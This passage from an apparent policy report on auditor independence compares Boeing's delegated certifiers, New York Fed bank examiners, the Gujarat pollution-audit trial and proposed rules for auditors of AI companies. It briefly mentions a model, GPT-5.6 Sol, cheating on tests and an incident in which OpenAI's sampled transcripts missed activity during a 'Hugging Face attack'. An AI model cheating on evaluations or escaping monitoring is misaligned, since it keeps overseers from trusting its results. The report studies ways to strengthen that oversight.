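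### Informing an auditor and acting as one

The employees whom METR interviewed at Anthropic, and the researchers who helped the investigators at OpenAI, gave information to an outside auditor. The auditor could compare their answers with other evidence or ask somebody else, and had to reach its own conclusion. Delegated Boeing employees reached the conclusion themselves when they approved a design for the FAA. The FAA had about one engineer for every 60 of these employees, so it could recheck only a small part of their work. An auditor has some chance of noticing what an informant leaves out, but the FAA could easily never learn that a question had come up.

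Informants and employees who act as auditors also need different protection. An informant mainly needs to be able to speak without punishment. An employee who acts as an auditor must also be able to refuse an approval the company badly wants, and to keep refusing for years while colleagues wait and managers set the employee's pay. The Boeing employees who asked about the single sensor and the repeated activations had been given this harder role without a reliable way to act even as informants. They might have done more good as informants reporting directly to the FAA than they did as its representatives.

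## Bank examiners stationed inside the banks they supervise

The employees who certified Boeing's aircraft depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. American bank examiners work for the supervisor instead of the bank, and the bank must by law hand over any information the supervisor requests. These advantages remove much of the pressure that Boeing's delegated staff were under. Even so, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the country's largest banks, concluded that its examiners had been too deferential to those banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

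### What examiners gain by staying

According to the news organisation ProPublica, David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, advised the New York Fed in 1997 to monitor banks continuously rather than visit each one once a year. By 2014, the New York Fed (2014) reported, each large, complex firm had a dedicated team of 12 to 40 people, and some of these examiners worked in offices at the bank.

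On-site examiners learn about a bank's activities sooner. On Friday 6 January 2012, for example, Goldman Sachs emailed its examiners about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that closed two days later. Examiners who visited once a year might have learned of the deal months afterwards, but two days still left little time to act.

Examiners stationed inside a bank can also ask the people involved what a transaction is for. *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014) distinguishes information from insight and gives an example from Beim's career. Around 1980, he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, which had begun to offer swaps, then a new type of derivative. New York Fed officials asked him to explain swaps, and he spent several hours doing so. They left with only an elementary understanding compared with the bankers who worked on swaps full-time.

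Beim thinks examiners defer to banks partly because they need this kind of help. In his experience, bankers share insights with people they work well with, and usually give a confrontational examiner only the facts. The earlier arithmetic about an auditor who holds back to protect future access therefore still partly applies, because a bank can stop volunteering explanations even though it can't evict its examiners.

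In 2012, after the Fed's team at Goldman had questioned the bank about the Santander deal, one examiner said he did not want to discourage it from disclosing such things. He suggested telling Goldman that questions were not necessarily criticism. Goldman had to answer the Fed's questions, but it had brought up the deal without being asked.

### Beim's review of the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked Beim to study what the bank should learn from the crisis. Beim worked through the summer with eight senior staff members and interviewed dozens of employees. He could ask anyone anything. He believed the team was bolder because the report was meant to stay confidential.

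The report said that staff deferred to their superiors and the whole organisation deferred to the banks. Examiners were afraid to speak up and managers wanted consensus, so criticism could get weaker at each stage of review. Some employees complained that the "relationship managers", the examiners then stationed at the banks, controlled access for the Fed's own risk specialists.

One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. Three weeks is hardly long enough to befriend bankers, so if the supervisor was right, newcomers were probably learning from their colleagues to defer to the banks.

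In his 2014 testimony, Beim said he had found the "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator fails to enforce rules strictly, rather than the strong form that Stigler had described. The review found no evidence that the New York Fed was putting banks' interests ahead of the public's.

These conclusions rest on what employees said soon after a disaster, when many would have been looking for explanations. Beim did not compare examiners' original findings with the versions that reached the banks, which would have shown how much the findings were softened and at what stage. But the eight senior staff members had no obvious reason to exaggerate how timid their own institution was, and the request to delete the quotation suggests that officials found it embarrassing.

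The report became public only because the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created, released it in 2011 with hundreds of other documents. By then, the New York Fed was reorganising. It began stationing specialists alongside the generalists inside the banks, and on 31 October 2011 it hired one, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, to examine Goldman Sachs.

### Segarra and the Goldman examination

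Segarra had more than 13 years of experience in compliance, keeping banks within the rules, but had never been an examiner. Worried by what she saw, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made the recordings public in September 2014.

Her main task was to determine whether Goldman had the firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that a Federal Reserve guidance letter, SR 08-08, recommended. She concluded that it did not. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman and had been one of the eight staff members on Beim's review, wanted her to change that conclusion.

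| Subject | What recordings or documents show | What people dispute or allege |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's policy | Minutes from December 2011 quote a Goldman executive: "there is no one policy per se". The bank's code of conduct had a section on conflicts | Whether the code and other documents amounted to an adequate policy |
| Silva's motive | Silva repeatedly asked Segarra to say that Goldman had a policy | Segarra alleges that he had feared Goldman would "explode" if clients learned it lacked one |
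| The dismissal | Silva fired her about a week after she refused | Segarra says it was retaliation; the New York Fed says it was based entirely on her performance |

Silva's objection to the wording was reasonable, because Goldman did have written rules on conflicts and a flat statement that it had no policy was easy to attack. Segarra answered that the rules fell far short of the guidance, and two compliance experts consulted by ProPublica agreed with her. The two positions were closer than the argument suggests. Silva proposed saying that Goldman had basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically, which would still have been a serious criticism.

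Silva may also have been thinking more about his own institution than about Goldman, since a milder finding might have had a better chance of getting past the Fed's lawyers. He told Segarra that the lawyers had decided Goldman had a policy and that he would "lose this entire case" because of her insistence. He had already lost an argument over the Santander deal, in which Goldman charged a fee to take some of Santander's shares in a Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, reducing the capital Santander had to hold. Silva considered the deal "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel restrained him, and he believed he had lost credibility by calling it fraudulent.

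On that reading, the pursuit of consensus that Beim had described softened the finding without any request from Goldman, and ProPublica's account of the recordings mentions none. If the lawyers were wrong about the policy, the public would still have got a weaker finding for a reason other than the evidence.

Segarra's colleagues also disagreed about her. Her supervisor, Johnathon Kim, praised her analysis but told her that people found her abrasive and that she used the word "definitely" too much. In some recordings she does cut people off, including her bosses. A former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". When Silva dismissed her, he said the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgment above everyone else's. Beim had recommended rating employees on their willingness to contradict their managers, so it is hard to distinguish the Fed's stated reason for dismissing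 her from the independence it had wanted in the people it hired.

### Why the lawsuit failed

Segarra sued the New York Fed and three of its employees in October 2013. The district court dismissed the case the following April in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). The law she relied on protects employees of banking agencies who provide information about a possible violation of "any law or regulation" or a few other kinds of wrongdoing. The court held that SR 08-08 was only guidance, so Goldman could fail to meet it without violating a law or regulation.

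The court also held that the law protects employees who disclose information, but not those who refuse to change a finding. A manager's request to change a finding could be evidence of why an employer fired someone. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a crime, but a private citizen can't sue to enforce that law.

In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with the lower court that Segarra had not stated a valid claim. Neither court decided why the New York Fed had dismissed her, so the ruling does not confirm the Fed's account. The case did expose a gap in the protection of examiners, who often have to judge banks against guidance and whose most important act of independence may be refusing to change a finding.

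### The Senate hearing

A Senate subcommittee questioned Dudley on 21 November 2014. Elizabeth Warren told him to fix the problem "or we need to get someone who will", according to the New York Times' *New York Fed Is Criticized on Oversight* (2014). Dudley disputed that there had been a long list of failures during his tenure and pointed out that the largest banks had more than doubled their best-quality capital since 2009. The extra capital made the banks safer, but it doesn't show that examiners had become more independent, because new capital rules and stress tests could have produced the increase even with timid examiners on site.

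Segarra's recordings covered only the meetings she attended, and Dudley's answers did correct one impression they gave. Segarra had found a clause in the Santander deal that seemed to require the Fed's "no objection". When a Goldman executive told examiners that the clause was only for the bank's benefit, they dropped the subject. But according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), Dudley said the Fed later made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had not approved the deal. He said the Fed also consulted the Bank of Spain, which had no objection.

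The banks elect three of the six directors who choose the president of their supervisor, the New York Fed. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington must approve the choice. Dudley, who had worked at Goldman for 21 years, stressed that directors who represent the banks have no part in the selection. Senator Jack Reed wanted the US president to nominate the New York Fed's head and the Senate to confirm the nominee.

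### Do examiners go easy on future employers?

Beim told the senators that the hope of being hired by a regulated company was a major cause of regulators' timidity. He believed that all bright mid-career regulators had this hope, and noted that Silva had left for GE Capital in 2013. Beim's theory is plausible, but Silva's move doesn't show that the prospect of such a job influenced him. Segarra had applied for jobs at Goldman several times and still reached a harsh conclusion about the bank.

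Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They used the public CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American banking regulators to track their job moves over about 25 years. They compared these moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, in each state and year.

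Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector during periods of intense enforcement, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. The pattern held when they compared states within the same year, so the national economy alone can't explain it. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left when enforcement was strict. The results instead fit a rival theory, "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. Under that theory, the danger would be overly complex rules rather than weak enforcement.

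The study can't show which regulators got the jobs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that banks hire two strict and two lenient examiners in a quiet year, then two strict and eight lenient ones during a crackdown, when they need more help. Departures would rise with enforcement, as the schooling theory predicts, but banks would still be rewarding leniency. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't rule out distortions at the level of individual regulators. The sample also seems to include agency staff of every kind, not just examiners. Lucca worked at the New York Fed.

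Earlier studies found more direct evidence on both sides. In one, state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to leave for the private sector. In another, members of the Federal Communications Commission who later joined the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines what happened after financial firms hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24% over the period. In the quarter after such a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and signs of risk management increased, especially if the new executive came from an agency that directly monitors financial risk. This suggests that firms hired former regulators for their skill. But a firm that had already decided to become more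 cautious might also hire a former regulator, in which case the hire would not have caused the change.

Share prices rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to the industry, on the day a firm announced it had hired a former regulator as an executive. Investors may have expected better management or useful connections, and we can't tell which from the price alone. The results also don't show how these executives had behaved as regulators.

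If banks hire examiners for their skill, an examiner who wants a job at one has a reason to be strict. Zheng's *The revolving door* describes the theory that regulators act aggressively to show future employers how capable they are. For example, finding a subtle flaw in a bank's accounts demonstrates a skill the bank may want. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved between government and industry issued more enforcement actions than those who did not.

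The research makes it hard to argue that the hope of an industry job generally makes regulators lenient, but it offers little evidence about deference that has other causes. Examiners might still avoid awkward questions because they want to stay on good terms with bankers they see every day, or because their own managers prefer consensus. Counts of enforcement actions also wouldn't reveal leaks of confidential information. At the hearing, Senator Sherrod Brown described a New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman and then received such information from a former colleague.

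### Rotation and what it costs

Beim's preferred remedy was to bar all officers of a bank regulator from working for any bank for three years after they left. The existing ban lasted one year and only stopped senior examiners from joining banks they had examined. A broader ban would prevent some conflicts of interest but could make recruitment harder. In the CV study, about 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest.

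The New York Fed relied more on moving examiners around. Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, said that examiners had to move to another institution after three to five years and now spent more time at headquarters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, has a similar rule for its resident inspectors. They work at a plant full-time and typically live nearby, but the agency discourages them from socializing with plant employees, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022).

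In 1997 the NRC's limit on these postings was five years. The NRC (1997) judged that the policy seemed to have helped inspectors stay objective, but it was already planning a trial of seven years. In September 2025 the commission extended the limit from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), not because new evidence showed that inspectors could stay longer without losing their independence.

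Rotation reduces examiners' knowledge of the bank they supervise. If an examiner needs a year to learn how a large bank works (an assumption for illustration), a team of 30 has ten people still learning at any time with three-year postings, six with five-year postings, and three with ten-year postings. New examiners depend most on the bank's staff for explanations, so frequent rotation can increase the dependence on insiders that makes examiners deferential.

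The NRC softens this trade-off in two ways. A new inspector normally overlaps with the old one for about three months, and every inspector spends at least a week a year inspecting another site, according to the agency's inspection manual (NRC (2026)). The overlap preserves knowledge, though it also lets outgoing inspectors pass on their view of which problems don't matter. The week elsewhere lets inspectors compare their own plant with another.

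Rotation would not have prevented the dispute at Goldman, because Segarra had been there less than seven months and Silva was new to bank supervision. Comparison with other banks was more useful. In April 2012 Segarra presented her findings to compliance specialists stationed at other banks, and they agreed that Goldman's policies fell short, according to her and another examiner who was present. These colleagues knew the guidance and did not have to work with Goldman every day, but they had no power to uphold the finding.

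The Federal Reserve's answer was to give the most important decisions to committees with members from several Reserve Banks, so that no single person or Reserve Bank could decide alone. This protects against the capture of a single supervisor, but a committee in Washington can consider only the disagreements that reach it. Beim thought centralisation was a mistake and wanted to give junior officers more authority. At the time of the hearing, the Board of Governors was about to review how dissenting views reached decision-makers.

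Segarra had offered to submit her conclusion with the evidence and let her superiors overrule her afterwards. The Fed would then have had a record of her finding, their decision and, ideally, their reasons. A later reviewer could have used it to judge whether they had corrected an overstatement or weakened a sound criticism. Silva wanted her to change the conclusion before she submitted it, and without her recordings, there might have been very little record of the disagreement.

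## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

American bank examiners can be deferential even though the banks don't hire them. Private auditors usually have a more obvious reason to be lenient, because the company they check chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked any other way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports their two-year randomised trial of an alternative, which they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

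### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with the potential to pollute heavily. Each plant in the category the trial covered hired and paid a certified private firm to audit it. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator.

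The scheme had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate if its reports were inaccurate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable.

The low price of audits suggested why. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some. Plants wanted clean reports at a low price, and auditors could provide both by making up the numbers.

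### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new scheme differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
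- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

The formula used for METR's interviews at Anthropic also applies to the repeat visits, but here the researchers set the 20% themselves. If plants were selected for repeat visits independently, an auditor who invented results at ten plants would have an 89% chance of facing a check on at least one of them.

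Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old scheme. The auditors there had no warning, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both arrangements.

| Result | Plant hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
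| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap, which Duflo and colleagues treat as false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The gap was widest for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

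The clustering of auditors' readings just under the limit is the clearest sign that they made some of them up. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose one slightly below the limit, since it passes the plant without looking suspiciously good. The repeat readings did not cluster there. They would have if plants had aimed to comply as cheaply as possible, or if officials had set the limit where most plants already were.

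Advance notice probably explains only a small part of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day, so an honest auditor might have found less pollution than a college team that arrived unannounced. But plants in the new scheme also knew the dates, and the gap there was only five points.

### The same auditors under both schemes

The researchers invited all the certified firms to join the new scheme and allocated plants at random among those that were interested. This reduced the risk that differences in the firms' honesty or skill, rather than incentives, explained the results. Nine of the 42 firms worked under both the new scheme and the old one in 2009, as did 15 of 34 in 2010.

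Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each of these firms' reports under the two schemes. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new scheme than under the old one. Its ability and general honesty were presumably much the same on both jobs, so the difference probably came from the terms of the work. Plants under the new scheme were no dirtier, so worse pollution doesn't explain the difference. A firm might have sent a better team to the plants where it expected checks, but that would also have been a response to the incentives.

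The improvement was less certain when the researchers compared these firms' reports directly with repeat measurements. The sample was much smaller, and a difference of that size could have arisen by chance about 12% of the time.

### Cleaner plants, and the limits of the result

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% fall. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

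The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to clean up. Similarly, an accurate audit of an AI company would probably change the company's conduct only if a regulator, customer or investor was ready to act on it.

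The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reporting improved in the first year, before pay depended on accuracy, so the other three changes together must have had some effect. When pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution under the new scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the pay helped, but it comes from a comparison over time, so something else that changed at the same moment could explain the rise.

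The parts also seem to depend on each other. An auditor nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional checks. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

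Gujarat adopted much of the scheme in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed price. The new guidelines also required checks on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

India's 2025 national rules follow the trial less closely. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment and a ban on auditors with ties to a project. But companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules leave payment of auditors to later government guidelines.

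### Bias that a fixed fee may not remove

Much of the misreporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate, since the same firms could report accurately when the terms changed. Auditors can also favour a client without realising it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010).

The first involved 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Nobody's pay depended on their answers. The auditors were probably unusually careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen,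 which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and because the consent form mentioned bias.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave their side a public opinion on the price. They then valued the company privately, and earned extra money if their figure was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

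The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Adjusting for the effect they noticed therefore wouldn't have corrected the bias.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some received a fee based on the sale price, and some could win future business from their client. The bias in private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups. In a third experiment, where every adviser received a fixed fee, the private valuations were still about $5 million apart, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. But with only about nine advisers in each combination of role and condition, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of money or friendship.

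The advisers also began their job by taking a side, which auditors should not do. The result applies most directly to an assessor who also helps the company, as Goodfire does at OpenAI, or has a business partnership with it, as Accenture does with Anthropic. It applies less directly to METR, though METR's staff also spend months working closely with company employees.

These experiments don't contradict the Gujarat trial, because the tasks were different. A second team can check a particulate reading, whereas the accounting problems had no clear answer. Judging whether an AI model's risk is "low" or "very low" is much more like the accounting problems. Random assignment and a fixed fee would remove an AI auditor's financial reason to please the company, but might leave some of the bias that comes from seeing the company as a client.

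### What carries over to AI

In AI, the closest equivalent to a smokestack reading is a test of a fixed model. A second team can repeat the test if the company keeps the model available and discloses the settings. Even then, honest teams may disagree, for instance about how to count cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second team's results, the auditor might earn the most by guessing that team's method.

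Claims about how a company trained or monitored a model are harder to check. After the Hugging Face attack, a second team rereading OpenAI's first 285 transcripts would have missed the same activity as the first team, because the transcripts were a poor sample. Repeat checks of company records work only if the auditor can draw its own sample from everything the company holds.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends random sampling of logs for the most demanding audits. Under its less demanding audits, auditors would take claims about computing power largely on trust. No outside team can cheaply repeat a training run to check such a claim.

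Central payment would help where companies now pay their assessors, as Anthropic pays Accenture. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for letting a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or for paying them from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the money could come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but finds too little evidence to choose among them. It calls for progress by the end of 2026.

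Paying auditors from a fund would do little for METR, which already refuses payment from the companies it assesses. METR depends on access, which only the company or the law can provide. Gujarat's plants had to accept the assigned auditor, and the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit. A similar legal duty on AI companies would reduce q, the added risk of losing access after an unwelcome finding, to nearly zero.

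Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised evaluation organisations employ only a few hundred people on advanced AI, and many of them cover just one kind of risk. A random draw could send biosecurity experts to review an argument about sabotage. Random assignment wouldn't prevent cultural capture if every candidate shared the companies' outlook. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, which raises the same trade-off as the rotation of bank examiners.

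The Gujarat remedies therefore mainly reduce an auditor's dependence on the company for fees and future work. Combined with a legal right of entry, they could also protect the auditor's access. They do much less to reduce the auditor's dependence on insiders for explanations. If an engineer misdescribes what a monitoring log records, a second team that asks the same engineer will probably repeat the mistake.

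They also don't settle who may read the findings. According to CAG, India's national auditor, Gujarat's regulator now assigns the auditors each year and receives their reports. But Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning* describes CAG's complaint that the reports were not public and lacked data on smokestack emissions.

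## Proposed rules for AI auditors who come from AI companies

Gujarat could assign auditors at random because dozens of certified firms knew how to measure a factory's smoke. Far fewer people can judge how a company trained and monitored an advanced AI model, and many of them learned to do it at the companies that now need auditing. An auditing organisation that hires them gains knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. But they also have friends at those companies, own shares in them and sometimes take pride in systems they built there. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the remaining auditors depend even more on the company's current staff for explanations.

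### A small, expensive workforce

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and 47 others, January 2026) put Apollo Research at roughly 15 to 20 staff and METR at 21 to 50. Demand for such staff will probably grow quickly. From 2028, an Illinois law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission yearly audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

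Evaluators have to compete with AI companies for staff. Around 2024, METR advertised a research post at $158,000 to $365,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a 2026 job advert, offers $286,000 to $503,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offers $402,048 to $578,583 to people who would work inside AI companies for up to several weeks at a time, investigating incidents. The jobs differ, so these figures don't measure a pay rise exactly.

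METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. But METR is a non-profit and has no shares to give, so an engineer who leaves an AI lab to join it gives up future shares in a company whose value could multiply. The engineer may still own the shares earned so far.

AI auditors need auditing skills as well as knowledge of how AI systems fail. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, describes little overlap between the people who understand AI and those who understand evidence, independence and the discipline of standing behind a written opinion. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in the essay that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

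*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes formal accreditation for auditors and extra training for academics who already have many of the technical skills. This would bring in more people who have no stake in the companies. A university statistician could already spot a badly designed test, but would still need someone to explain the company's logs.

### Who pays the evaluators

Money is probably no longer METR's main constraint. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In November 2025, it had said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The $71 million would cover about 145 salaries for a year at the middle of the cyberforensics pay range, not counting office and computing costs.

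Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024. In January 2026, he launched a much smaller non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The table compares AVERI with METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. It draws on METR's description of itself, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, MINT Research and *Frontier AI Auditing*.

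| Evaluator | Staff | Funding | What it accepts from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 25 technical and 7 operations staff named, besides leaders and policy staff | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Free use of models; no company money, and no donations from frontier AI company employees |
| AVERI | Planned for 14 | $7.5 million raised towards $13 million, at launch | Free use of models; no cash from frontier companies or their executives, but donations from other employees |
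| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Publicly funded |

METR's ban on donations from AI company employees is stricter than its earlier policy. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual staff at these companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

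AVERI's donors who work at AI companies are hard to classify. Brundage calls them "people who know where the bodies are buried" and says they want more accountability. A company that wanted a lenient auditor would be unlikely to choose them to influence one. But AI company employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so they would have less to give if the companies lost value. An institute that relied on their gifts would have a financial interest in the industry's success, even if every donor wanted harsh audits. The risk depends mainly on what share of the budget comes from these employees.

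Another of AVERI's funders is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes insurers as "natural principals for auditing services", meaning suitable clients for auditors. The argument is reasonable, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. The paper lists its authors' affiliations, but readers can weigh the argument better if they also know about the funding. Other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the rules come partly from people who would have to follow them.

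AVERI's first evaluation, published in August 2026, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, not a model from Brundage's former employer. The test ran in a sealed computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI took no payment. It gave Google a confidential report, and the public description of the method left out the model's scores.

The sealed environment reduces the trust each side needs in the other, but it still requires experts. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and checking code. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code, and it relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the environment was secure.

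Smaller evaluators may find it harder to refuse money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many risk becoming directly dependent on funding from the companies they evaluate. SecureBio, for example, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether it received money.

### The rules proposed in January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor's pay never depend on what the auditor finds. An auditor who is paid the same whatever the findings may still hope that a favorable report will bring another contract, so the paper also recommends that auditing firms avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, fees from a single client are typically limited to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly total.

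Those limits would be hard to meet in such a concentrated industry. If all clients paid the same, an audit firm would need at least seven to meet a 15% limit and at least ten to meet a 10% limit. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, so a firm that audited all six and did no other work would break both limits. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve smaller AI companies.

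It also proposes that firms keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and other services. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, would struggle to meet that condition if it audited Anthropic.

The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* is more lenient about shareholdings than financial auditing rules are. *ET Section 100*, from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, treats an auditor as no longer independent if anyone the rule covers has a direct stake in the client or a material indirect one. The proposal bans direct stakes only for lead auditors, on the grounds that a wider ban could exclude too many of the few people who can do the work.

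A former employee may have no quick way to sell their shares, because many AI companies are private. Owning an index fund of technology companies is a milder conflict than owning the shares directly, because an unfavorable audit of one AI company would barely change the fund's value. Shares in a rival can give the auditor a reason to be harsh. Promising the shares to charity doesn't fully remove the conflict, since the auditor may want the charity to receive as much as possible.

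The paper proposes public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. To be useful, a register would have to give at least the rough size of each holding, because an entry of "holds shares" could mean $5,000 or $5 million.

Cooling-off periods would apply both to company staff who become auditors and to auditors who join companies. The paper doesn't specify how long they would last. A long gap lets loyalties fade, but it also makes an auditor's knowledge out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days. A two-year gap would span six or seven such releases, after which a former employee might no longer recognise the company's tools.

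A waiting period that applied only to the former employer would deprive auditors of much less expertise. In late 2025, for instance, METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham, who had most recently worked as a data scientist at OpenAI. A company-specific rule would keep a recruit like him off assessments of OpenAI for a time but let them assess Anthropic or Google. METR would lose the recruit's inside knowledge only on OpenAI assessments, where the conflict of interest would be strongest but the knowledge would also be most useful.

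The case for a waiting period between working at an AI company and auditing one rests more on auditors' friendships with former colleagues, their unsold shares and the awkwardness of criticising their own recent work than on their hope of a later industry job. Research on bank regulators gives little reason to think that such hopes generally make people lenient.

### When only a former employee can read the evidence

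*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise if requiring a long gap between employment and auditing would exclude too many experts. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such ties. This should work well when the lead auditor can check the subcontractor's answer, but it can fail otherwise.

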